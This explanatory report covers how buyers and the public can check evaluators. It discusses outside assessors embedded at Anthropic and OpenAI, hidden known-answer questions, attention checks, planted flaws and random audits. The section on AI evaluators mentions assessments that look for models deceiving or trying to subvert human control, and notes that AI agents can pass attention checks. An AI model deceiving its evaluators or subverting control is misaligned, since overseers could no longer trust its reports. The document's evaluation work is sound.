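Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Some agencies charge the companies that issue the debt, while others charge the investors who use the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

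Comparing ratings of the same companies is a strength, because neither agency could look better by rating safer borrowers. But nobody assigned the payment models at random, and the agencies may also have differed in their methods or access to information. Investors aren't neutral customers either, since those who already own a bond may prefer that its rating stay high. Still, the payment model is a likely cause because the difference in ratings grew with the business at stake, and a general difference in method would not obviously grow with the size of the client.

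This kind of conflict can also arise inside a single agency. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged certain bundles of debt more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business. The difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades.

### Outside evaluators of AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outside organisations inspect their models and safety work, and each company chooses which organisations to let in. The public relies on the resulting reports, much as the Gujarat regulator was meant to rely on the audits. The documents discussed here show who can influence the evaluators and how, but none shows an evaluator softening a finding.

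Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its first embedded evaluation arrangement on 18 September 2026. Evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic will pay for this work directly, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, though it argues that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It therefore has a business relationship to protect, but as a large customer it also has some bargaining power, and it is hard to say which matters more. The $1 billion or more that each company expects to invest in building evaluation capacity over five years is not Accenture's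 fee.

In October Anthropic gave similar access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR's six evaluators publish. It can still redact non-public information, but METR may tell readers when this has happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

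In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to trust its judgment on the evidence they can't see.

At least one review suggests that METR can publish a verdict less favourable than the company's own. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under older terms, Anthropic could have blocked such a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes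 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under a veto of that kind, but Anthropic did not use it, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

OpenAI set out its earlier terms for outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offered to pay all of them, though some declined, and promised that payment would never depend on the results. It also reviewed and approved their publications before release. A year later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

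Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these agreements in detail. For six weeks, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report and hears disputes.

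### How these terms compare with Gujarat's

Neither company has its evaluator assigned at random, and OpenAI even approves the individual people. Screening them is reasonable because they will see confidential systems. Random assignment would also be harder here than in Gujarat, where more than 30 certified firms were available and more wanted the work than the experiment needed. Still, an outside body could draw lots among four or five acceptable organisations, which would at least stop a company from quietly dropping a strict one.

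The record on payment is mixed. Transluce's refusal of a fee removes the most direct financial pressure, and OpenAI's promise that pay won't depend on results resembles the fixed fee in Gujarat. But the Gujarat fee also came from a central fund that the plants did not control. Anthropic's payments to Accenture lack that protection, which Anthropic implicitly acknowledges by saying it would prefer pooled funding. Even if this year's fee doesn't depend on results, the company can choose another evaluator next year. An unpaid evaluator also has something to lose, because it needs the company's permission to continue. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

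OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules are worth having, but auditors under Gujarat's old system still passed plants that should have failed, despite a three-year limit on each auditor and the threat of decertification.

The terms that Transluce published include no close equivalent of the return visits, and no second team will repeat a random part of its work. METR's reviews come somewhat closer, since METR examines the evidence behind conclusions that Anthropic has already reached about itself. In Gujarat, though, the colleges checked the outside auditors, and a similar check here would require a second organisation to review a sample of METR's work.

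Paying for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. A technician can return to a chimney and measure the soot again, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain. A bonus for agreeing with a second reviewer might then reward evaluators for guessing that reviewer's opinion.

Apollo Research has the right to tell the public how OpenAI limited its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the four-month agreement between them, under which a team of six will look for signs that models try to subvert human control. By early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*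 (2026). Other safety researchers had already complained that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised, as NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Restricted access can produce a favourable report even if the evaluator is honest, because an evaluator can only report problems it had a chance to find. "We found no sign of subversion" means much less if the team couldn't look where subversion was most likely. A buyer reading such a report should check what the evaluators asked to see and what the company refused. Transluce has promised to publish both.

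## Testing evaluators with questions whose answers are known

In Gujarat, the engineering colleges checked auditors by going back to the same chimneys. A buyer of preference comparisons can prepare a check before the work starts by mixing in items whose answers it already knows. These known-answer questions should look like any other item to the evaluator. Software can mark the answers at almost no cost, so the buyer can test every evaluator every week.

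The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a pool of questions. Experts agree on the answer to each one and write down why it is right.
2. Hide the questions at random places in each evaluator's queue, and give different evaluators different ones. If they make up 5% of the work, someone who delivers 1,000 comparisons a week answers 50 of them. At 50 cents each, that costs $25 a week for answers that add no new data.
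3. Set a pass mark before looking at anyone's results, based on how people the buyer trusts score on the same questions.
4. Decide in advance what follows a failure. The buyer might offer training, re-check the person's recent work, withhold a bonus or end the contract.
5. Retire each question after a certain number of uses and add new ones.

The same pool can supply an entrance test to check that someone can do the work. Only the hidden questions show whether they are still doing it months later.

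When a good evaluator fails a test question, the question may be flawed. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, hides test cases among its real ones. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe a test sample of cocaine in which an analyst also reported methamphetamine. The analyst was right, because the staff who prepared the sample had contaminated it.

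### Choosing the questions

Liu and colleagues say that the answer to a good known-answer question must be certain, and that the question must look like the rest of the work.

A good test question has a clear answer and looks like an ordinary item. On a pair that splits opinion 55 to 45, a careful evaluator picks the majority answer only five percentage points more often than someone guessing at random. On a question that careful people get right 95% of the time, the gap is 45 points. The number of questions a buyer needs to tell the two evaluators apart is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so clear questions reduce it by a factor of about 80. The questions should look ordinary because the buyer wants to learn how the evaluator treats ordinary items, and someone who recognises a test can take special care over it.

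To find such questions cheaply, Liu and colleagues use a reward model. For each pair of answers, the model gives a probability p that people would prefer the first, and the certainty of the pair is

2 × |p − 0.5|

The model's certainty about a pair is 0 when it expects an even split and 1 when it has no doubt. The buyer ranks all the pairs by certainty and takes the top few dozen, and then experts discard any whose answer they consider doubtful. The pairs already have the right format because they come from the ordinary work.

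Liu and colleagues tested the ranking on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. Two other reward models showed a similar pattern. The AI model GPT-4 produced the labels in one dataset, so agreement there is weaker evidence of what people prefer.

The expert filter is still worth paying for. If the key is wrong on one in ten questions, a careful evaluator who would otherwise score 95% scores 86%, the same as if they had guessed on a fifth of the questions and the key were correct. Experts should also look for patterns across the pool. If the reward model's confidence is highest when the better answer is also the longer one, an evaluator who always picks the longer answer will pass. Including enough pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better would prevent this.

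Agreement between people can replace the reward model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, needed test questions for the subjective task of labeling excerpts from community conversations in New York by theme. They had 15 people label the same excerpts and kept four questions on which 13 or 14 of them agreed. Later annotators saw two of these among 20 ordinary excerpts, and the failure rate was 11.6%. But if a careful newcomer agrees with the majority about as often as the first 15 people did, honest disagreement alone would produce a failure rate of 7% to 13%, so carelessness may have caused few of the failures.

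### The experiment on Prolific

Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific, a platform for finding paid research participants. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot answers to requests such as how to smuggle weapons across a border, and picked the safer answer in each pair. Two of the pairs were test questions. Half the participants got realistic test questions, the two pairs that a reward model was surest about. The other half saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone received a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both test questions right.

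The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so an unusual choice was probably a mistake, and the pairs could be used to measure the quality of each person's work. Among people given realistic test questions, those who got both right scored 92.2% on the seven pairs, and those who got at least one wrong scored 81.1%. With instructed questions, the scores were 90.3% and 83.3%. The realistic questions therefore separated better work from worse more clearly, with a gap of 11 points compared with 7.

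Liu and colleagues expected this result, but the sample was small. If ten of the 45 people in each group failed, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two gaps by about seven points, and the observed difference was four. The instructed questions were also flawed because the researchers chose the required response at random. In at least one case, people had to select the more harmful answer in a task about choosing the safer one, so someone who ignored the instruction may have been reading carefully.

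The experiment had no group without test questions, so it can't show whether the questions made anyone work harder. It offers modest evidence that realistic questions sort evaluators better.

### Attention checks

The instructed questions in that experiment are a common kind of attention check, which survey researchers use to find out whether people are reading. Pew Research Center asked 62,639 respondents to choose "Silver" if they were paying attention, and only 1.4% failed. Pew classed some respondents as bogus, meaning that they gave low-quality answers that bias the results, but 84% of these passed the check, so most of them were reading the questions. AI agents can pass standard attention checks too, according to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026).

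Gordon and Cozzolino (2024) compared types of check in *Checking the Checkers*. All were related to measured attention, but the most common type was very poor at telling attentive people from inattentive ones.

Honest people also fail attention checks. Prolific's *Failed attention checks* explains that when a check looks much like the questions around it, people may skip the instruction because they don't expect to need it. Realistic known-answer questions avoid this problem because an evaluator who treats one like any other item gets it right.

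Prolific restricts how researchers can use checks. Under the rules in *Why do you need checks in your study?*, a check must be easy to read and must not rely on memory. In a study of five minutes or longer, a participant has to fail two checks before the researcher can reject the work. Researchers can't reject anyone for failing a comprehension check, which tests understanding of the task. These are sensible minimum standards for a buyer of judgments as well.

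Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, show how noisy such checks can be. In one survey experiment they re-analysed, respondents faced four attention checks, with pass rates between 69% and 81%. The results of the checks had correlations of between 0.41 and 0.47 with one another, but the correlations would have been 1 if every check had measured the same attentiveness perfectly.

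Three attention checks are enough to estimate how many people were attentive, provided that, among equally attentive people, mistakes on one check are unrelated to mistakes on another. Three checks produce eight patterns of passes and failures, which give seven independent frequencies, since the eight sum to one. There are also seven unknowns: the share of attentive people and, for each check, the pass rates of attentive and inattentive people. Two checks would give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

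In another experiment, 66% of participants answered all three comprehension questions correctly on the first attempt, but Nakamura and Imai estimated that a larger share had understood the material. A buyer who keeps only work from people with perfect scores will throw away some good work.

### Setting the pass mark

Take a test of ten questions with two choices each and a pass mark of eight. Assume that a careful evaluator is right 95% of the time and a guess is right half the time. For someone with attention share η, the chance of getting any one question right is

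a = 0.50 + 0.45η

and the chance of getting exactly k of the ten right is

C(10, k) × aᵏ × (1 − a)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from ten. Adding the results for eight, nine and ten gives the chance of passing. For a pure guesser this is (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or about 5.5%.

The table also shows longer tests. Each uses the highest pass mark that at least 98% of fully careful evaluators would reach.

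| Questions | Pass mark | Pure guesser passes | 50% attention passes | 80% attention passes | Fully careful evaluator passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 45% | 85% | 99% |
| 20 | 17 | 0.1% | 16% | 70% | 98% |
| 50 | 44 | Below 0.01% | 0.7% | 44% | 99% |
| 100 | 90 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% | 16% | 99% |

Ten questions are enough to catch most evaluators who read none of the items, but someone who reads only half of them passes almost half the time. Fifty questions catch nearly all of these half-readers. Evaluators who skip a fifth of the items are much harder to detect, and even 100 questions miss about one in six of them. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred questions, which fits these figures.

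Repeated testing makes it more likely that a careful evaluator will fail by chance. Such an evaluator fails the ten-question test only about 1% of the time, but over a year of weekly tests has a 45% chance of failing at least once. If the buyer acts only after two failures in a row, the chance of wrongly acting against a careful evaluator during the year drops below 1%. An evaluator who reads only half the items would still fail twice in a row within eight weeks about 85% of the time. The buyer can also combine five weeks of answers into one 50-question test, although this takes longer to reveal a recent decline.

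With a fixed pass mark, evaluators can ease off until they score just above it. Ipeirotis (2011) warned that a fixed mark also excludes middling workers whose answers are still useful.

### Easy questions and hard judgments

The table assumes that an evaluator who doesn't read carefully guesses at random. But a quick skim may be enough to judge a very clear pair. Someone who skims every item might get 90% of the clear pairs right, and so pass the ten-question test 93% of the time, while doing little better than chance on the close pairs. The two criteria therefore conflict somewhat, because the questions with the most certain answers are unusually easy and so differ from much of the ordinary work.

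Forensic firearms testing shows how much a test's difficulty can matter. Examiners compare marks on bullets to judge whether the bullets came from the same gun. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that error rates on a major commercial test are usually 1% or less. The president of the company that sells the test has acknowledged commercial pressure to make it easier.

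In a 2023 version, examiners compared four bullets with one from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. On three of them, examiners wrongly declared a match 19% of the time. The fourth came from a visibly different type of gun, and 98% of examiners ruled it out. If all four bullets had been like that one, the same examiners would have looked almost perfect. Some of the difficulty came from unclear marks in some of the test sets.

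Houston's analysts completed all 901 of their hidden test cases satisfactorily between 2015 and 2018. This is good evidence that they handle routine cases reliably, but because no analyst failed, the results can't show which of them are best at difficult cases.

Buyers who want harder questions need a source for the answers. On the three difficult bullets, nearly half of the responses were "inconclusive", and the company accepted this as correct because it was the most common response. A key built from majority opinion measures agreement with the majority, and it can penalise an expert who notices something others have missed. For many preference comparisons, it is still the best key available. But when an answer can be objectively wrong, the buyer can insert a subtle mistake into a correct solution and ask which version is better, so that the question is hard but the right choice is certain.

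### Planted flaws for testing critiques

Written critiques have no single correct answer, but the buyer can still test the evaluators who write them by planting a known mistake in a document and checking whether the critique mentions it. Each planted mistake should be specific enough that two markers would agree on whether a critique identifies it.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) used a version of this design to test twelve AI systems that review scientific papers. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and planted errors in citations, mathematics and numbers, along with general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the main text. Each type of error came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. They spread each paper's twelve flaws over three copies, four in each, to keep the number of mistakes realistic, and left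 a fourth copy clean. Three AI models from different companies then voted on whether each review had found each flaw.

On the astrophysics papers, the best system found 71% of all flaws but only 47% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 27% of those errors. A buyer who looked only at the total would miss this weakness. Results by severity are also useful, because a critic who finds only blatant errors may be skimming.

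The clean copies measure false alarms. Without them, a critic can raise its score by listing every possible complaint, which is what paying per finding encourages. On the clean copies, most of the systems had false-alarm rates below 10%.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers but did not measure false alarms. The best system caught 71 errors and made 512 comments, while the worst caught 30 and made 125. Many of the extra comments may have been right, since the papers also had faults that Litvak had not planted. But we can't tell from these counts how much of the best system's lead came from better judgment and how much from making four times as many comments.

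Litvak also found that useful test errors are hard to write. The first set was so easy that the AI models caught almost all of them. Deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main outcome, produced harder errors. Seven of the final 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. A buyer who plants only wrong statements would not discover that a critic overlooks missing information.

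Pass marks for critiques have to be much lower than for two-choice questions. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which more than 400 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ examined each of three papers containing nine major errors. On average they found about three or fewer, so a pass mark of eight out of nine would fail nearly everyone. In a 1998 study described in *The Peer Review Process*, no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors.

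Planted flaws can distinguish better reviewers from worse ones. On one of the BMJ papers, reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally good and had found each error independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4.

A buyer needs a fair number of planted flaws to measure one critic's detection rate. If the critic finds 24 out of 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. Planting 40 flaws at four per document takes ten documents, plus some clean ones. The buyer also has to keep track of the altered copies so that nobody later relies on one.

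### Keeping the questions unrecognisable

Published research shows that evaluators can learn to spot test questions, and a small pool makes this easier. If each evaluator answers ten test questions a week, a pool of 50 starts to repeat after five weeks. With 200 evaluators, each question appears about 40 times a week, so people who compare notes will soon recognise it.

It matters whether evaluators recognize test questions, because people may take more care when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which crime laboratories received both declared tests and tests disguised as ordinary cases. The laboratories made more errors on the disguised tests.

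In Houston, a quality division separate from the analysts prepares the test cases and aims to make them 5% of the workload. Analysts reported spotting 51 of the 901 completed cases, or about 6%, though the figure was 11% in the section that tests seized drugs. The true number may be higher, since an analyst can notice a test without reporting it. Analysts recognised some tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff learned to write more messily. An analyst who correctly identifies a test gets a gift card, while a wrong guess costs $1. Analysts also have to explain what made them suspicious, and the staff use the explanations to improve the disguise.

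A company that buys preference comparisons could add a button for evaluators to report suspected tests. It should also draw new test questions from current work, so that their topics and style don't become dated, and avoid telling evaluators which ones they got wrong until it has retired those questions.

Comparing scores on old and new questions can reveal a leak. Suppose an evaluator gets 38 of 40 old questions right but only 28 of 40 new ones. If the two sets were equally difficult, chance would produce a drop that large about once in 300 times. The new questions might be harder, so the buyer should check how other evaluators did on them before accusing anyone. If many evaluators show the same drop and trusted experts don't, the buyer should replace the old questions and disregard recent passes that relied on them.

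## Re-checking a random sample of finished judgments

Known-answer questions can leak, and they are often easier than the rest of the work. An audit avoids both problems by checking ordinary judgments chosen after delivery, so evaluators can't take special care over the audited items. Audits cost much more, though, because a better judge has to decide every audited item from scratch.

### How to run an audit

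When a batch of work arrives, the buyer uses a random number generator to pick some items from it. A more reliable judge, such as a specialist or a senior evaluator, judges each item again without seeing the first verdict or knowing who gave it. The buyer then compares the verdicts and, if they conflict too often, might retrain the evaluator, rewrite unclear instructions or have someone redo the batch. The buyer should decide what counts as "too often" before looking at any results, as with the pass mark for test questions.

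The reviewer should judge each item without seeing the first verdict, because it is easy to approve a verdict without reading the item. A lazy reviewer who can see the first verdict will approve nearly everything, and gaming will go unnoticed. If a reviewer who can't see it guesses instead, the guesses will contradict about half of the verdicts on two-choice items. That is unfair to the evaluators, but it at least alerts the buyer to a problem.

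Even a small audit is expensive. Suppose an evaluator delivers 1,000 comparisons a week at 50 cents each, and the buyer has an expert re-check 5% of them. If the expert charges $60 an hour and spends four minutes on each of the 50 items, the audit costs $200, which adds 40% to the $500 labelling bill.

### Drawing the sample

If evaluators know that the buyer checks the first ten items in every batch, they can read those and guess on the rest. They can safely know the audit rate, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did, as long as they can't predict which items will be checked.

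A random draw also gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. Reviewers who pick suspicious-looking items will find more errors per hour, but their results will make the batch look worse than it is. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, raise the same concern about software that searches for likely errors. Such software is useful for cleaning up a dataset, but the items it selects can give a biased error rate. A buyer can use both random and targeted checks and keep the results separate.

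The sample should be drawn at random from the whole batch, since bad work often comes in runs. Suppose an evaluator makes 200 judgments a week in ten sessions of 20, and fakes every judgment in one session. A random sample of 20 judgments from the whole week has an 89% chance of including at least one fake. If the reviewer reads all 20 judgments from one randomly chosen session, the chance is 10%.

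It makes sense to audit a larger share of the work of new evaluators, who have no record yet, and of people who failed an earlier audit. The same applies to judgments where a mistake would do serious harm, such as safety ratings. To estimate the overall error rate, the buyer then has to weight each group's results by its share of all the work. Suppose new evaluators produce a tenth of the work and have an error rate of 20%, while everyone else has a rate of 5%. The true overall rate is 6.5%. If the buyer audits 20% of the newcomers' work and 4% of the rest, the raw error rate among audited items will be about 10%, because newcomers' work makes up more than a third of the sample.

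### The chance of catching a fake

If an evaluator fakes a share f of the judgments and a reviewer recognises a fake with probability d, the chance that an audit of n items catches at least one is

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

If 10% of judgments are fake and a reviewer audits 20 at random, the chance of drawing at least one fake is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the reviewer recognises a fake only 30% of the time, the chance of catching at least one falls to 46%.

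| Fakes | Reviewer recognises a fake | 20 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always | 88% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 30% of the time | 46% | 78% | 95% |
| 2% | Always | 33% | 64% | 87% |
| 2% | 30% of the time | 11% | 26% | 45% |

An evaluator who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so even a perfect reviewer catches only half of the guesses on average. An evaluator who guesses on 10% of items and judges the rest correctly will get about 5% wrong, which gives a random audit of 20 items a 64% chance of finding at least one error.

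A careful evaluator who reads everything and gets 5% of the items wrong has the same 64% chance, so one wrong answer is weak evidence of gaming. A fabricated detail, such as the nonexistent function in the report to curl, can be much stronger evidence, unless the sender trusted a chatbot. The buyer has to decide how many ordinary errors to tolerate.

### How many errors to tolerate

Auditors can estimate the error rate from the sample and judge whether it is acceptable, but small samples give imprecise estimates. Klie and colleagues calculated the margins of error for a batch of 1,000 items with a true error rate of 5%. At 95% confidence, the margin is plus or minus 4 percentage points when 100 items are audited, and auditing 200 narrows it only to 2.75 points.

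Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method that the US military first used to check deliveries of equipment. The buyer decides only whether to accept a batch, without measuring its error rate. A simple plan is to audit 50 items and accept the batch if at most two are wrong. A large batch then passes 92% of the time if 2% of its items are wrong, about half the time if 5% are wrong, and 11% of the time if 10% are wrong. This plan would suit a buyer who can tolerate 5% errors, but a stricter buyer needs a larger sample.

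A reviewer can often stop early by using sequential sampling, which means checking items one at a time until the error count is clearly low enough to accept the batch or high enough to reject it. Klie and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL 2003, a dataset of sentences with names marked in them, where 6.4% of the sentences contain an error. Their strict plan was meant to accept batches with 1% errors and reject those with 3%. A fixed sample required 585 sentences, but the sequential version needed only 92 on average. The reduction was smaller on a dataset with 2% errors, from 682 items to about 460. That error rate lies between the two standards, so the reviewer has to check more items before deciding.

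### When honest experts disagree

All of this assumes that a mismatch between evaluator and reviewer means somebody made an error. On preference comparisons, that often isn't true.

Liu and colleagues calculated how often an evaluator and an expert will agree. Let p be the chance that a careful evaluator prefers the first answer and pₑ the chance that the expert does. They agree if both pick the first or both pick the second, which has probability

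p × pₑ + (1 − p)(1 − pₑ) = (1 + c)/2, where c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

Guesses agree with the expert half the time, so the overall chance of agreement for an evaluator with attention share η is

η × (1 + c)/2 + (1 − η) × ½ = (1 + cη)/2

Here c, averaged over all the items, measures how clear-cut they are. It equals 1 if the evaluator and the expert always favour the same answer, and falls towards 0 as the choices get closer. If the expert's tastes match the public's, c is about 0.8 for pairs that split opinion 95 to 5 and 0.2 for pairs that split it 72 to 28. At 55 to 45, c is only 0.01, and a fully careful evaluator agrees with the expert 50.5% of the time.

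The next table shows how many audited items it takes to tell a fully careful evaluator from a less careful one. The counts are based on a 5% chance of wrongly flagging the careful evaluator and a 20% chance of missing the less careful one.

| c | Split of opinion | Agreement at 100% attention | Agreement at 80% attention | Items to tell 100% from 80% | Items to tell 100% from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
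| 0.8 | 95 to 5 | 90% | 82% | About 100 | About 20 |
| 0.5 | 85 to 15 | 75% | 70% | About 480 | About 80 |
| 0.2 | 72 to 28 | 60% | 58% | About 3,700 | About 600 |

With c at 0.2, an evaluator who delivers 1,000 comparisons a week would need almost four weeks to produce enough work for the audit, and the expert would have to redo all of it. Liu and colleagues point out that the buyer might as well have the expert label such material instead.

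Their estimate of 100 to 500 items is a lower bound for an ideal test, and they say it is probably far too optimistic. If every pair split opinion 72 to 28, their bound would be about 140 items for the same total error. A reviewer who always knew which answer the majority preferred would need about 640, and an ordinary expert would need 3,700 because their own taste adds noise to every comparison.

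For the same money, the buyer can reduce this noise more by paying a single expert to review more items than by paying a panel to vote on each one. If three experts vote on each pair that splits opinion 72 to 28, the audit needs about half as many items but three verdicts on each, which is about 1.5 times as many verdicts in total.

Choosing clearer pairs helps much more. Before seeing the evaluator's answer, the reviewer can record whether a careful person could reasonably disagree with the reviewer's own choice. The buyer then counts mismatches only on the clear pairs. This has the same weakness as easy test questions, but it makes the audit affordable, and about 20 clear pairs are usually enough to expose someone who reads only half the work.

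A low agreement rate can also have an innocent cause. The formula contains only the product of c and η, so no number of audits can separate the two. An evaluator who reads everything but has somewhat different tastes from the expert (c = 0.64) agrees with the expert 82% of the time. So does one who shares the expert's tastes (c = 0.8) but guesses on a fifth of the items. To tell them apart, the buyer could ask the evaluator to explain some of the disputed choices, or have an expert with different tastes review the same items.

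### Making shortcuts unprofitable

A buyer doesn't have to catch every shortcut. If r is the share of items the buyer audits, F the penalty and s what the evaluator saves by skipping the reading, a shortcut that reviewers always recognise stops paying when

r × F > s

In the earlier example, an evaluator who guesses saves three minutes and 40 seconds per comparison. At $7.50 an hour, that time is worth about 46 cents. With a 5% audit rate, the penalty would have to exceed $9 to outweigh that gain.

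Real audits miss lucky guesses and penalise honest mistakes. If reviewers mark a guess as wrong with probability g and a careful answer as wrong with probability h, reading carefully lowers the risk of a penalty only by the difference, so the condition becomes

r × (g − h) × F > s

With g at 50% and h at 15%, the penalty has to exceed $26, which is more than 50 times the payment for the comparison. Even a careful evaluator then loses an average of about 20 cents per comparison, out of 50 cents of pay. Auditing more items allows a smaller penalty but doesn't reduce this loss, because honest mistakes are then penalized more often. With clearer items, where careful people are wrong on only 5% of those that count, the average loss falls to about five cents. The buyer would have to raise the rate by at least the average loss to keep careful evaluators from being worse off.

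Few people would accept a $26 fine on a 50-cent task, but losing a good job can cost them much more. Someone who earns $2 an hour more than they could elsewhere, and expects another 1,000 hours of work, stands to lose $2,000. Because dismissal is so severe, the buyer should base it on many audited items. It also does little to deter someone who can open another account. A milder option is to make people redo work that fails. Heywood, Siebert and Wei cite a field experiment by Shi (2010) in which workers who thinned trees had to redo sampled trees that fell short of the standard. Workers on a piece rate produced more than those on an hourly wage, without a drop in quality.

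Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, tested how the audit rate affects careless work. They hired 60 students in Shenzhen to type in survey questionnaires, and 59 finished the four-week job. The students were assigned by lottery to a morning or an afternoon shift. Each day, supervisors checked a random 50% of the morning workers and 10% of the afternoon workers. For the first seven working days of the experiment, everyone earned a fixed wage, and workers who did badly on a check were only reprimanded. After that, the students earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, minus a fine for errors if a supervisor checked them that day. A checked worker who had typed 50 questionnaires with a 4% error rate would lose 3.6 of 60 yuan. The researchers already had a verified copy of the data, so a computer could count everyone's errors, including those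 in work the supervisors hadn't checked.

| | Errors, fixed wage | Errors, piece rate with fines | Words per day, fixed wage | Words per day, piece rate with fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% checked | 3.54% | 3.69% | 14,200 | 15,900 |
| 50% checked | 3.54% | 3.37% | 11,300 | 12,200 |

Under the fixed wage, the two groups made errors at the same rate, so checking more often did not improve the work when the only penalty was a reprimand. Once workers were fined for errors, the loosely checked group became slightly less accurate and the closely checked group slightly more accurate. The resulting gap was 0.32 percentage points, or about a tenth of all errors. The effect may have been small because the fines were small. A typical worker in the closely checked group could raise average pay by only 2% to 3% by eliminating every error.

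The closely checked workers also typed about a fifth less. Heywood and colleagues suggest that supervision without rewards demotivates people. But one group always worked mornings and the other afternoons, so the time of day may have contributed to the difference. The change in error rates is better evidence, because a steady difference between the shifts would not affect it.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) analysed a similar problem, students grading one another's essays, in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. They proposed that a teaching assistant re-mark a random sample. A student's reward depends on agreement with the assistant for the sampled essays and is a fixed amount for the others. The assistant can make mistakes, as long as a student who reads the essay is still more likely to agree with the assistant than one who doesn't. Under this rule, careful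 grading is worthwhile for a student whatever the other students do.

Gao and colleagues compared this simple rule with adding peer prediction, which scores evaluators by comparing their answers with other evaluators'. They proved that, for a large group of such schemes, the combination needs at least as many trusted checks as the simple rule. For instance, students could all grade by length or grammar and agree with one another without judging the content. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the proof assumes much of its conclusion. The proof covers only schemes in which, without trusted checks, evaluators would earn more if they all skipped the work, even if the work took no effort. So it doesn't rule out better forms of peer prediction. The simple rule is still a good starting point for a buyer who already has a trusted reviewer.

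### Who audits the auditors?

Reviewers can be careless too, and some know less than the people they review. The trade union CWA quotes a business specialist who had worked for Outlier, one of Scale's platforms. A reviewer without business expertise had marked down one of the specialist's answers.

Reviewers' mistakes matter most when the evaluators are good. Suppose an evaluator and a reviewer are each right on 95% of clear two-choice items, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 9.5% of the items, and the reviewer will be wrong in half of those cases. Even a reviewer who is right 99% of the time would be wrong in about one disagreement in six. Before penalising anyone, the buyer should send each disputed item to another reviewer, who also judges it blind.

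This won't reveal errors on which the evaluator and the first reviewer agree. To find those, the buyer can give a random fifth of all audited items to two reviewers, neither of whom knows about the other. If both are right equally often, with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on a share A = a² + (1 − a)² of two-choice items. Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If two reviewers agree on 80% of clear items and their mistakes are independent, each is right about 89% of the time. Their accuracy may be lower if they make the same mistakes, for instance because they both favour longer answers.

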